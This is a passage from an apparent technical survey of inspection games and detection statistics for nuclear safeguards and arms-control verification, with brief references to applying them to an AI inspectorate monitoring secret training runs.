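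A thief who knows which test is in use will choose the plan that the test detects least often. The best plan succeeds 91% of the time against the separate tests, 86% against the totals of five, and 74% against the overall total. The overall total therefore gives the highest guaranteed chance of detection, but that chance is only 26%, and the alarm comes only at the end.

### Tests for frequent balances

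Inspectors have three main ways to use a series of balances:

- A single-period test compares each new balance with a fixed trigger.
- A cumulative test, known as CUMUF, compares the sum of all the balances since the start of the year with a trigger.
- CUSUM keeps a running total that never falls below zero.

Inspectors can run the cumulative test once at the end of the year or check the running sum after every balance. Checking after every balance allows an earlier alarm, but noise builds up in the sum. If errors are independent, the noise after 25 balances is five times as large as after one, so an abrupt loss late in the year is much harder to detect than the same loss in January.

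CUSUM and the single-period test can be compared by the average number of balances each needs to detect a continuing loss. Here, both tests average one false alarm per 200 balances at a compliant plant, errors are independent, and the CUSUM is designed for losses of one standard deviation per period.

| Loss in each period | Single-period test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1.5 balances | 2.0 balances |
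| 1 standard deviation | 17 balances | 7 balances |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 53 balances | 22 balances |

CUSUM is slightly slower to detect large losses but more than twice as fast to detect small ones. That makes it a good general choice for an inspector who doesn't know the thief's plan, though a detection time of 22 weekly balances is still five months.

Real balances are harder to work with because their errors are correlated. The closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next, so if the operator overestimates it, the first balance comes out too low and the second too high. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) describes one remedy, which is to subtract from each balance the part that earlier balances predict. The remaining figures are uncorrelated, but this does not solve every problem that correlation causes.

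Errors that repeat from one period to the next make a protracted diversion harder to detect than independent errors do. Argentesi and colleagues simulated a simple process in which part of each error was random and part stayed the same throughout, as with a badly calibrated instrument. The standard deviation was 0.24 for one balance and 3.61 for the sum of 25 balances. If the errors had been independent, the standard deviation of the sum would have been only 1.2. Repeated errors in measuring receipts and shipments accounted for about 96% of the variance of the sum. Calibrating the instruments used for those measurements would therefore improve detection of a protracted diversion more than any change of statistical test.

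Argentesi and colleagues also tried to avoid choosing a time span in advance. Their method tests every run of consecutive balances, 325 runs in a series of 25, and looks for a pattern in the results that can suggest when a loss began and ended. When a thief took 0.735 units in one period, three times the standard deviation of a balance, the method detected the loss 53% of the time with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A test of the 25-period total would detect it 7% of the time. A test of the right balance alone would detect it 91% of the time, but the inspector would have to know which balance to test.

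The comparison with the 25-period total makes the pattern method look better than it is. An inspector could test all 25 balances separately, with the same overall false alarm probability, and detect this abrupt loss at least 55% of the time. The pattern method's advantage is that it detects abrupt diversion about as well as these separate tests do and also tests for longer losses.

Avenhaus and colleagues compared several procedures on a model plant that reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. They found no procedure that was best in all circumstances and left the choice to governments and safeguards authorities. They also advised against using every procedure at once, because the combined false alarm rate would get out of control. A more modest proposal is to run two CUSUM tests, one for abrupt diversion and one for protracted diversion.

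*Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* reaches a similar view after calculating average detection times for protracted losses at an industrial-scale plant. An inspector cannot have both the most sensitive and the most timely detection, so the paper discusses how to select a test instead of recommending one.

Average detection time is also an awkward goal for an inspectorate. Avenhaus and colleagues point out that it assumes monitoring with no fixed end, while the parties to the non-proliferation treaty have an interest in regular statements that no material is missing. An AI inspectorate that had to certify compliance every year would face the same difficulty. For technical reasons, Avenhaus and colleagues limited the total chance of a false alarm over a fixed period in their own comparison.

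Adding other kinds of data can improve detection even when a better test would not. In *The Integration of Process Monitoring for Safeguards*, Cipiti and Zinaman added the operator's readings of flow rates and bulk mass to the plutonium balances of a simulated reprocessing plant. They simulated four diversions, including abrupt and protracted ones, early and late in the run. In the first three, the alarm came before the loss reached half a significant quantity. Because the operator supplies these readings, inspectors would need a way to confirm that they were genuine.

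### The best test when timing does not matter

In the example with 25 balances, the overall total gave the highest guaranteed chance of detection. Avenhaus had proved a general form of this result for normally distributed errors, and later built a game on it with Zamir. In the game, the violator wants a fixed amount of material and decides in advance how much to take in each period. The inspector chooses a test with a given false alarm probability and decides at the end whether to raise an alarm. Neither side cares when the material goes missing.

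Let m be the list of amounts taken in each period and Σ the covariance matrix of the balances. The diagonal of this matrix contains the variance of each balance, and the other entries show how the errors of each pair of balances move together. The solution takes three steps:

1. If the inspector knew the plan m, the best test would weight the balances by Σ⁻¹m. Its detection probability would rise with the number m′Σ⁻¹m.
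2. The violator therefore picks the plan that makes this number as small as possible while still adding up to the full amount. The solution takes from each period in proportion to the sum of that period's row in Σ.
3. With this plan, Σ⁻¹m has the same value in every period. The best test gives every balance equal weight, so it uses only the total.

Neither side can improve on this outcome. If the inspector tests only the total, every plan has the same chance of detection, so the violator gains nothing by changing the split. If the violator follows the row sums, no other test with the same false alarm probability detects the diversion more often. For a total amount M, the detection probability is

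1 − β = Φ(M/s − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)),

where s is the standard deviation of the total and s² is the sum of all the entries in Σ.

With two equally accurate balances, both rows of the covariance matrix have the same sum, so the violator takes half in each period whatever the correlation. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2 and the covariance is −0.5, the row sums are 0.5 and 3.5. The violator then takes one eighth in the first period and seven eighths in the second, when the measurements are less accurate.

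When the inspector adds two consecutive balances, the inventory between them cancels out, because it ends one period and starts the next. The best test therefore ignores every inventory taken during the year, and an inspector who cares only about the guaranteed chance of detection gains nothing from the extra measurements in near-real-time accounting.

But the inspector then has to wait until the December test, and a violator who took 8 kg of plutonium metal in January could have finished the weapon parts many months earlier. Avenhaus and colleagues describe this as a conflict between a high probability of detection, which favors a late test, and a short detection time, which favors intermediate tests.

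### When early diversion does extra harm

Avenhaus and Zamir put this conflict into a game with two periods. The violator needs a critical amount, which they set at 1. Taking less is worthless, and taking more brings no extra gain. The game proceeds as follows:

1. The operator takes an amount m, which may be zero.
2. Both sides see the first balance, and the inspector either raises an alarm, which ends the game, or continues.
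3. The operator either takes the rest or retreats.
4. Both sides see the second balance, and the inspector decides whether to raise an alarm.

As in the one-period game, the inspector loses 1 and the operator gains 1 if a full diversion goes undetected. If there is an alarm, the inspector loses a and the operator loses b, whether or not anything is missing. This game adds a weight d for early diversion. If the operator takes m in the first period and the inspector lets the game continue, the inspector loses an extra d × m.

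Avenhaus and Zamir solved the game numerically for equally accurate balances with a correlation of −0.6. The table gives their results for b = 2.0 and a = 0.8. The two rows for the first period alone follow from the published thresholds and amounts.

| | d = 0.05 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share taken in the first period | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| First balance that triggers an alarm | 3.28 | 2.27 | 1.72 |
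| False alarm probability, both periods | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.106 |
| False alarm probability, first period | 0.0005 | 0.012 | 0.043 |
| Detection probability, both periods | 0.387 | 0.390 | 0.404 |
| Detection probability, first period | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.081 |
| Probability of a violation | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

When early diversion hardly matters, the inspector almost never raises an alarm after the first balance, and the solution is nearly the same as the test of the total. As d rises, the inspector lowers its threshold for an alarm after the first balance, and the violator responds by leaving more of the diversion for the second period. The inspector then gives the first balance less weight in the final test. At d = 0.6, that weight is 0.83 times the weight of the second balance.

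Putting more weight on early diversion mainly changes when alarms occur. As d rises from 0.05 to 0.6, the overall detection probability goes up by less than two percentage points and false alarms become about a third more common, but the inspector's chance of catching a violation in the first period rises from almost nothing to 8%. That chance would be 11% if the violator still took half at the start, so the violator's response cancels part of the benefit.

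Detection barely changes because the operator must remain willing both to comply and to violate. A false alarm hurts a compliant operator as much as a justified one hurts a violator, so the condition from the one-period game becomes

1 − β = (1 + bα) / (1 + b).

With b = 2, each extra percentage point of false alarms requires only two thirds of a point more detection. When early diversion matters more, the inspector's expected loss rises from 0.60 to 0.68 and the operator's from 0.16 to 0.21.

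### Units and the meaning of q

Avenhaus and Zamir do not state the standard deviation of a balance, but it can be calculated from their error rates. When d = 0.05, first-period alarms are so rare that the final test is effectively a test of the total. A false alarm probability of 0.080 and a miss probability of 0.613 then imply that the diversion shifts the total by 1.12 standard deviations. The diversion equals the critical amount, 1, so the total has a standard deviation of 0.89. The correlation between the balances is −0.6, so each balance has a standard deviation of 1.

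The critical amount equals one standard deviation of a balance, so the triggers in the table are multiples of the critical amount. If that amount is 8 kg of plutonium, the first-period trigger falls from about 26 kg to 18 kg and then to 14 kg as d rises. Even when early diversion matters most, the inspector would ignore an apparent first-period loss of 8 kg, one bomb's worth, because measurement error so often produces an apparent loss of that size.

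The symbol q has two meanings. In the tables it is the probability of a violation, but in the description of the computed equilibrium it is the probability of legal behavior. The results fit the first meaning. For d = 0.05, q is 0.608 and the miss probability is 0.613, and their product, 0.373, is the published probability of an undetected violation.

A violation rate near 60% results from the chosen costs and is not a forecast. With a = 0.8, a false alarm costs the inspector 0.8, while a correct alarm at the end saves it only 0.2. By the cost-ratio rule, the inspector should wait for a posterior of 0.8, which leaves ample opportunity to cheat. In a second set of results with b = 1.2 and d = 0.05, lowering a from 0.8 to 0.1 cuts the probability of a violation from 70% to 6%, while the false alarm probability stays at about 15%.

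The correlation of −0.6 is also rather extreme. If the operator measured all three inventories equally well and their errors were independent, the correlation could not fall below −0.5. A value of −0.6 requires the operator to measure the inventory between the two periods less accurately than those at the start and end.

### How the costs affect early alarms

In the one-period game, the inspector's losses affected how often the operator cheated but not the inspector's error rates. When timing matters, they affect the error rates too. With b = 1.2 and d = 0.6, raising a from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the first-period trigger from 1.92 to 1.04 and raises the false alarm probability from 16% to 25%. The inspector raises more alarms even though it loses more from each one. Avenhaus and Zamir explain that the inspector expects more cheating because the operator takes advantage of its reluctance to raise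 alarms.

Harsher penalties have a mixed effect. The following results are for a = 0.8 and d = 0.05:

| Operator's loss from an alarm (b) | Probability of a violation | Detection probability | False alarm probability | Probability of an undetected violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 87% | 86% | 50% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 61% | 39% | 8% | 37% |
| 2.8 | 54% | 30% | 5% | 38% |
| 6.0 | 41% | 16% | 2% | 35% |

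Raising the penalty leaves the inspector better off, as its total expected loss falls steadily from 0.78 to 0.42. The operator cheats less often, but the inspector also relaxes its test, and undetected violations at first become more common and then decline slightly. Someone who judged the system only by undetected violations would therefore prefer the smallest penalty, even though it comes with false alarms against half of all compliant operators.

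### Whether a violator would retreat

The operator sees the first balance before deciding whether to take the rest. A high balance increases a violator's risk of detection, because the inspector will count it in the final test. Avenhaus and Zamir prove that in equilibrium the operator completes the diversion if the first balance is below a cutoff and retreats if it is above. The cutoff is higher when the operator has already taken more, because taking the rest will then add less to the second balance.

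They then argue that the violator never retreats in the equilibrium they compute. Suppose every violator would retreat if the first balance exceeded some level. After such a balance, the inspector would know that no diversion could be completed. A later alarm would then achieve nothing that an immediate one could not, so the inspector would do better to raise the alarm at once. That alarm would end the game before the violator could retreat.

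The published numbers do not fit this argument. In the case with b = 2.0 and d = 0.05, the violator takes half at the start and the first-period trigger is 3.28. Suppose the first balance is 2. If the violator completes the diversion, it has a 33% chance of escaping the final test and an expected loss of 1.00. If it retreats, it has a 58% chance of avoiding an alarm and an expected loss of 0.84. The violator therefore does better by retreating, even though the balance is below the trigger and the inspector has not raised an alarm.

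Under these payoffs, a violator who has taken half should retreat whenever the first balance is above about 1.26, which would happen in roughly 22% of violations. When d = 0.6, the threshold is about 1.0. The computed strategies are therefore in equilibrium only if the violator must complete a violation once it has started. Avenhaus and Zamir proved that the operator must mix its first-period choices, but they only conjectured that it mixes between zero and one other amount. If the violator is free to retreat, the true equilibrium probably has a different form, so the figures for d are best read as results for a violator committed to its plan.

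The option to retreat makes starting a violation less risky, because the violator can wait for the first balance before deciding whether to continue. But a retreat also prevents the main harm, since less than the critical amount is worthless in this model. An intermediate balance can therefore stop a diversion without any alarm, if the violator sees the result and expects the inspector to take it into account later. The benefit would be smaller if the violator could keep what it had taken and take the rest the following year.

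## Choosing when to inspect when the violator chooses when to cheat

A nuclear plant closes its material balances on known dates, and a violator can plan around them, but many inspections have no fixed date. An inspectorate limited to three site visits a year must decide when to make them, and a violator must decide when to cheat without knowing the inspectorate's plan. Even a visit that could prove a violation will miss it if made in the wrong month.

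In Dresher's game, the inspector spreads m visits over n periods. The inspected party can count the visits and violates at most once. A visit exposes a violation in the same period but not one from an earlier period. Bernhard von Stengel solved a general version in *Recursive Inspection Games*. If the violation succeeds, the party gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector catches it, the party loses b and, in the simplest version, the inspector gains b.

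Suppose there are two periods, one visit and a penalty of b = 1. The table gives the party's payoff for each pair of choices in the first period.

| | Party complies at first | Party violates at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits at once** | 1 | −1 |
| **Inspector saves the visit** | 0 | 1 |

If the inspector visits at once and finds nothing, the party can cheat safely in the second period. If the inspector saves the visit, a party that complied in the first period knows the visit is coming and complies again. Let p be the probability of an immediate visit. The party expects p from complying at first and 1 − 2p from violating at once, and these are equal when p = 1/3. The same calculation for the inspector shows that the party violates at once with probability 1/3. The party gains 1/3 on average.

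With n periods and m visits left, the inspector should visit now with probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m),

where

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)

and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. In the example, s(2, 1) is b + 2 = 3 and s(1, 0) is 1, which gives 1/3 again. If capture ends the game but carries no extra penalty, b is zero and only the last term of s remains. Then p = C(n − 1, m − 1)/C(n, m) = m/n, so every possible set of dates is equally likely.

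A penalty makes it better for the inspector to save visits for later. With a single visit, the inspector should be 1 + b times as likely to visit in the last period as in any one earlier period. A party that waits for the last period takes no risk, because it cheats only if the visit has already happened, while a party that cheats earlier risks the penalty. The inspector therefore has to save the visit for the last period more often, or the party would do better to wait.

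The party's expected gain from a single violation is C(n − 1, m)/s(n, m). With three visits in 12 months, this gain is 0.75 without a penalty, 0.40 if b = 2 and 0.05 if b = 10. The gain never reaches zero, because the visits may run out while there is still time to cheat.

### When the inspector may already have missed a violation

The formula for p seems to require the inspector to know whether the party cheated in months without a visit, which no inspector knows. One might expect the best plan for the remaining months to depend on this.

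When the party wants only one violation, the inspector can always act as if that violation were still to come. If the party has already succeeded, the inspector has lost and no later visit can change that, so the timing of the remaining visits matters only if the party has not yet succeeded.

Von Stengel proved that the same holds for a party that wants several violations. Suppose there are three periods, one visit and b = 1. A party that wants one violation cheats in the first period with probability 1/4, and a party that wants two does so with probability 5/12. In both cases, the inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/4 and, if it hasn't used the visit, in the second with probability 1/3.

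Von Stengel showed that the inspector can ignore the party's past successes only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the party would have gained from it. Suppose the penalty is always 1, and two periods and one visit remain. The inspector should visit at once with probability 1/3 if the next violation is worth 1 to the party, and with probability 5/11 if it is worth 5. So if the penalty is fixed and the last of several thefts completes a bomb, the inspector would want to know how many thefts have already succeeded.

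### When every undetected day counts

In Dresher's game, a violation either succeeds or fails. In a playing-for-time game, the violator benefits from every day the violation goes undetected. The best-known game of this kind grew out of work on when to check machines for hidden faults. In 1982, Diamond replaced the faulty machine with an opponent who starts the violation at the worst moment for the inspector.

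The inspector makes one hidden inspection during a period of length 1, and a second inspection at the end detects any violation. Both sides need to keep their timing unpredictable, because the party would start cheating just after the hidden inspection if it knew the date, and the inspector would inspect just after the cheating began if it knew when that would be.

A party that is ready to start cheating at time s loses a day of cheating for each day it waits. But if the inspection falls on a day it waits, the party avoids early detection and can then cheat for the remaining 1 − s of the period. The expected loss and gain are equal if the probability density of inspection at time s is 1/(1 − s). That density adds up to a probability of one at time 1 − 1/e, or 0.63, so the inspection always comes before then. The party starts cheating at time zero with probability 1/e and otherwise at a random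 time before 0.63. On average, it cheats undetected for 1/e, or 0.37, of the period.

If the party can see inspections, random timing has no advantage, and the inspector may as well announce equally spaced dates. Avenhaus and Krieger give solutions for both cases, which for a period of one year and perfect inspections come to:

| Inspections before the final one | Undetected time if they are hidden | Undetected time if the party sees them |
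|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 2 | 11 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 12 | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

When there are many inspections, hiding them from the violator nearly halves the time a violation goes undetected, so matching them would take almost twice as many visible inspections. Inspectors can hide a remote check of meter data, but usually not a site visit.

With two hidden inspections, a single random number sets both dates. The first falls in the first 22 weeks and the second between weeks 22 and 41, and an early first inspection always means an early second one. A draw in the middle of the range puts them in about weeks 11 and 34. Avenhaus and Krieger recommend moving each inspection to the nearest practical date, since the formula might give an impractical time, such as 2:17 a.m. on a Sunday.

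### Adding errors to the timing problem

Rothenstein and Zamir modify Diamond's model so that its single hidden inspection can miss violations and raise false alarms. The inspected party learns from a false alarm that the only hidden inspection is over, so it starts cheating immediately.

Their formulas, and a version by Avenhaus and Krieger without false alarms, give these results as fractions of the period:

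| | Latest time for the hidden inspection | Expected undetected time |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.63 | 0.368 |
| α = 0.05, β = 0 | 0.64 | 0.372 |
| α = 0, β = 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.449 |
| α = 0.05, β = 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.452 |

With both errors, the undetected time rises to about 0.45, almost entirely because of the misses. A missed violation continues until the final inspection.

Because of that final inspection, no hidden inspection takes place after 0.56. A party that plans to start at 0.56 has only 0.44 of the period left. The small chance of a false alarm, which would let it start sooner, raises its expected gain to 0.45, the same as from starting at time zero. Any later start would gain it less, so the party never plans one. An inspection at 0.7 could therefore find only the same violations as one at 0.56, and would find them later.

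The cutoff therefore depends on a perfect inspection at a known date. Nuclear inspectors can come close to this by taking a full inventory of the plant. An inspectorate with no such check for secret computing should not copy the rule and leave the last 44% of the year unwatched.

Rothenstein and Zamir take the false-alarm probability α and the missed-detection probability β as given, and attach no direct harm to a false alarm. Under that assumption, an inspector who could move along the trade-off curve through α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, which has a signal strength of about 2.5, would choose an α of about 0.25. That would cut β to 0.035 and the undetected time to 0.40. But an inspector who has to answer for false alarms would be unlikely to accept one in every four inspections of a compliant party.

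Avenhaus and Krieger add costs for false alarms and allow the party to comply. If there is one perfect inspection a year and the party can't see it happen, the party complies if the penalty outweighs the gain from 19 weeks of cheating. If it can see the inspection, the penalty must outweigh the gain from 26 weeks.

### When detection counts only inside a window

A critical-time game suits a single secret training run better. In 2001 Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus published a game of this type, which Avenhaus and Krieger describe in detail. The year is divided into L windows, each as long as the time within which the inspector must detect a violation. The party either complies or picks one window in which to cheat. The inspector picks k windows and inspects at the end of each. If the party cheats, an inspection after the end of that window is too late. Both sides make their plans at the start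 of the year, and the party learns nothing about the inspections during the year.

Without false alarms, the inspector should give every window the same probability of an inspection, k/L. In Diamond's game a late start is worth little, so late inspections are a waste. Here a violation in December succeeds as completely as one in January. If an undetected violation gains the party 1 and a detected one costs it b, the party complies when

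(1 − β)k/L ≥ 1/(1 + b).

The left side is the probability of detection in time. The right side is the same minimum that applied to a single announced test without false alarms.

Avenhaus and Krieger apply the condition to a night watchman on a 12-hour shift, which contains 48 periods of 15 minutes. A burglar needs 15 minutes, and the penalty is three times the gain. The watchman must then make rounds in a quarter of the periods, or one round an hour on average, at times the burglar can't predict.

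The number of inspections required rises quickly as the decision window gets shorter. In the earlier example, a 20-week training run left a window of 12 weeks, and a 10-week run left a window of two weeks. With b = 2 and β = 0.1, the inspector must cover 37% of the windows. In a 48-week working year, that means two inspections for the 20-week run and nine for the 10-week run.

In the 2001 game, false alarms lead the inspector to shift effort toward the early windows. They do harm only before a violation, since the game ends soon after the violation. A party that plans to cheat late therefore faces more inspections and risks more false alarms, which makes late cheating less attractive. Avenhaus and Krieger found that the equal probabilities return if false alarms after a violation count too. They take this to show how sensitive such games are to their assumptions, but the shift can be tiny.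 With two windows, one inspection, b = 2, a loss of 0.5 per false alarm, α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the inspector chooses the first window 50.3% of the time instead of 50%.

### Choosing the false alarm probability

Canty and colleagues took α as given, but Avenhaus and Krieger also ask which value is best. They assume the inspector can commit to α in advance. The inspector should then choose the smallest α at which the party still complies, as with a single announced test.

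Their example has two windows, one inspection and a signal strength of 1.5. The party loses 10 if the inspector catches it and 3 in a false alarm. Solving their equations for three different gains from an undetected violation gives:

| Gain from an undetected violation | Values of α at which the party complies | Best α | Detection probability if the inspection is in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 and above | 0.11 | 61% |
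| 6 | 0.30 to 0.91 | 0.30 | 83% |
| 12 | none | — | — |

The more the party stands to gain from cheating, the stricter the test has to be. In the middle row, an α above 0.91 fails to deter cheating because complying no longer protects the party from alarms.

In the last row, no test is good enough to deter cheating. One inspection in two windows catches at most half of all violations, so a party that cheats has at least an even chance of gaining 12 rather than losing 10, and that chance is worth taking. An α of about 0.3 minimizes the inspector's expected loss, but the party still cheats, and the loss is only slightly lower than if the inspector never raised an alarm. To deter the party, the inspector needs a second inspection or a larger penalty.

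In Dresher's game, where the party can count the visits, no value of α deters cheating completely. The inspector can still benefit from a test that makes the party comply when it knows a visit is coming. In an example with a gain of 12, a penalty of 6 and a signal strength of 1.5, the test has this effect at an α of about 0.16. At that α, the inspector's expected loss drops from 9.4 to 8.5, on a scale where an undetected violation counts as a loss of 11.

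### Visits that the violator can count

Being able to count the visits gives the party a large advantage. The next table gives the party's expected gain over 12 months when b = 2 and each visit detects any violation in the same month.

| Visits in the year | Party sees and counts the visits | Visits are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0 |

Four visits are enough to make cheating pointless if they are hidden from the inspected party, but six are not enough if the party can see them. The party keeps its advantage even if the inspector commits to the odds of a visit in advance, because it can still cheat once the visits run out.

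In 1976 Thomas and Nisgav studied a related game that helps explain the difference. A smuggler must cross a strait within a certain number of nights, before the cargo loses its value, and customs officers can patrol on only some of them. In Avenhaus and Krieger's version, the smuggler decides before the first night whether to cross at all. The condition for deterrence is then the same as for hidden inspections, even though the smuggler can see the patrols. With two nights, one patrol and b = 2, a smuggler who decides to cross expects to lose 0.5, so the smuggler stays home. With the same values, the party in Dresher's game expects to gain 0.25, because it can wait for the inspector's visit and cheat only afterward. The visible visits fail to deter it because it can put off deciding whether to cheat. Dresher's game is the better guide to agreements because a government that has signed one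 can nearly always put off that decision too.

A fixed quota of visible visits is therefore a poor rule to write into an agreement. *Recursive Inspection Games* mentions an alternative, in which the treaty sets an overall frequency of inspections and a public random device decides when they happen. If each month has a one-in-three chance of a visit, regardless of earlier visits, the party can't predict the next visit by counting past ones. With b = 2, its expected gain from cheating is then zero in every month, as with four hidden visits. The inspectorate would need a flexible budget, because it would average four visits a year but make seven or more in about one year in 15.

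## Models of states that suspect a hidden weapons programme

A government that suspects a rival of secretly building a weapon has to decide whether to wait, bargain or attack, whereas an inspectorate that finds a violation can report it and leave the response to others. Political scientists have modeled the government's choice mostly for nuclear weapons. Because an attack would harm both sides, each has a reason to look for a settlement first.

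### Waiting while a program matures

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model two states that divide a disputed stake between them. State A is the stronger. State B can invest in nuclear weapons, which it can build only by completing two stages of development. Each period has three steps:

1. A may learn which stage B's program has reached. Often it learns nothing.
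2. A either attacks, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the stake. B accepts the offer or goes to war.
3. If there is peace, B decides whether to invest. Investment may complete one stage, both or neither.

Everyone can see when B has the weapon. A then has to offer B a larger share, because B would now do better in a war. B cannot credibly promise not to use this advantage, so without a deal it always invests.

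Suppose a period is a year and A would win a war with probability 0.9 now, but 0.55 once B has the weapon. War costs A 0.05 of the stake every year and B 0.01, figures that Bas and Coe use in their own illustrations. Each side values next year at w = 0.9 of this year. If A knows that B has completed the first stage, it attacks when

r₂ × [w / (1 − w)] × (shift in power − total cost of war) > 1 − A's yearly value of war,

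where r₂ is the chance that B completes the second stage within a year. The left side is the expected loss from letting B try for another year. The right side is what A gains by waiting, since B will accept nothing for now in the hope of getting more later. Here the shift in power is 0.35, the total cost of war is 0.06 and A's yearly value of war is 0.85. A therefore attacks if r₂ is above about 6%.

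Usually A has to estimate the stage. Time has passed, which suggests progress, but B has not tested a weapon, which suggests the opposite. Let r₁ be the chance of completing the first stage in a year. After i years without news, the odds that B has reached the second stage are

r₁(a + a² + … + aⁱ), where a = (1 − r₂) / (1 − r₁).

With r₁ = 30% and r₂ = 10%, A's estimates are:

| Years without news | Probability that B is in the second stage | Chance of a weapon within a year |
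|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 28% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 47% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 60% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 94% | 9.6% |

If A has a 10% chance each year of learning which stage B has reached, it attacks after two years without news, when the chance that B will have a weapon within a year passes 6%. News that B is still in the first stage restarts the two-year count, so a crisis can build up and then disappear. In earlier models, the threshold for action fell as a known deadline approached, but here A has to estimate the deadline, and a lack of news makes it seem closer.

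Silence would be less alarming if the second stage were easy. With r₂ = 50%, A's estimate would never rise above 43%, because a program that had reached that stage would probably have produced a weapon already.

### Better intelligence and more weapons

An attack based on silence can be premature. Bas and Coe call a war "mistaken" if B turns out to be still in the first stage. Solving their equations for the example shows what happens when A's chance of learning the stage rises from 10% to 50% a year:

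| | 10% chance of news | 50% chance, same patience | 50% chance, new equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of silence before A attacks | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B gets the weapon | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| A attacks | 92% | 90% | 86% |
| A attacks by mistake | 45% | 23% | 9% |

Better intelligence nearly eliminates mistaken wars but lets more programs succeed, because A more often learns that B is still in the first stage, which gives B more time, and because A becomes willing to wait longer. A is still better off on average. Slowing a program can also make it more likely to succeed. If sabotage cut r₂ from 15% to 10%, A would wait two years instead of one, and B's overall chance of getting the weapon would rise from 5% to 8%.

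Bas and Coe tested the model on 22 episodes in which a state could have attacked another's nuclear programme. They counted a programme as nearing success if the low end of the estimated time left was four years or less. They report that a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explain the character and outcome of most episodes.

The test relies on a good deal of judgment. Bas and Coe had intelligence estimates only from the United States, so they often used these in place of other potential attackers' views. For some programmes they had to infer or assume an estimate. They say that dropping several doubtful cases does not change the results. But a government that already wants to attack may look harder for signs of progress, so the estimate may partly reflect the decision it is supposed to explain.

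A larger limitation for anyone judging ambiguous evidence is that, without a deal, B is never innocent. A mistaken war in this model comes from misjudging B's progress, whereas a false alarm in an inspection game is raised against a party that has complied. Fuhrmann's study *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* includes a good number of attacks or planned attacks on programs that were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards.

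The model also assumes that both sides know their interests conflict. *Hedging for Better Bets* drops this assumption. In its model, a declining state can adopt limited containment, which reduces what a rising rival gains by faking cooperation. The rival's cooperation is then strong enough evidence of benign aims that preventive war is no longer rational, even if the shift in power is large.

### Bargaining over the response

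The inspector in earlier models could only raise an alarm or wait, but a government can also offer something in return for restraint. In a later paper, Bas and Coe found that such a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without it. Avoiding that conflict creates a gain, which the government can use to reward the suspected state without ending up worse off.

Deals are most likely when B's programme is rudimentary or when A believes the programme is close to success. In a late deal, A can credibly threaten immediate conflict instead of sanctions, but it must also offer B more. If B expects the better offer, it will refuse an early deal and keep building. A government that makes generous offers only when a breakout is near may therefore encourage other states to get close to a breakout.

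### Attacking without evidence

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models uncertainty about whether a programme exists at all, whereas A in Bas and Coe's model is unsure how far one has progressed. One state can invest in a military capability that would shift the balance of power, and its rival may fail to detect the investment. If the rival could see every investment, the threat of a preventive war would deter the first state and keep the peace. When the rival can't, the first state may be tempted to invest secretly and present it with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

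In a simplified version, investing lowers the investor's payoff by 5. If the investment succeeds, it transfers 50 from the rival's payoff to the investor's. A strike stops the investment and lowers each side's payoff by 20. Monitoring never raises a false alarm, and the rival always strikes when it detects an investment.

| Chance of detecting an investment | Probability of an investment | Probability of a strike when nothing is detected |
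|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 90% |
| 30% | 49% | 83% |
| 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 60% | 63% | 38% |
| 65% | 0% | 0% |

In the first four rows, the rival strikes without evidence only because the probability of a hidden investment is 40% (20/50). Three in five of those strikes hit a state that has not invested. This is the same mixed equilibrium as in the inspection game, except that the false alarms come from a lack of evidence instead of noisy measurements.

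At first, better monitoring makes investment more common, because the rival strikes less often when it finds nothing. Once the chance of detection passes about 64%, investing is no longer worthwhile even if the rival never strikes without evidence, so both investments and strikes stop. A modest improvement in monitoring that fell just short of that point could therefore look like a failure.

### Better detection and fewer inspections

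*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) studies countries that have signed an arms control agreement but have no outside body to enforce it. Each must judge the other's compliance from imperfect evidence. Wittman derives several "paradoxes of information." In one of them, countries use a verification technology less often when it is better.

In the inspection game with the payoffs used earlier, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter a violator. An inspection that catches half of all violations must therefore take place 67% of the time, but one that catches 90% is needed only 37% of the time. So an inspectorate may be right to use its best method rarely.

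Better verification can also make accusations more doubtful. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill points out that a suspicious finding deserves more trust when it comes from a more reliable system, but such a system also deters cheating, so a violation is less likely to begin with. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and half of all parties cheat. A suspicious finding then means an 80% chance of a violation. If a system that is right 95% of the time deters all but 5% of parties, the same finding means only a 50% chance. The second system is far better, but its findings are harder to act on. Officials who demand unambiguous evidence could therefore choose the worse system.

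These models take the quality of monitoring as given. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, object that Wittman and others assumed monitoring might miss violations without asking why the parties don't agree on monitoring good enough to catch them. One possible answer is that closer monitoring could harm even an innocent party.

### Why an unarmed state may refuse inspectors

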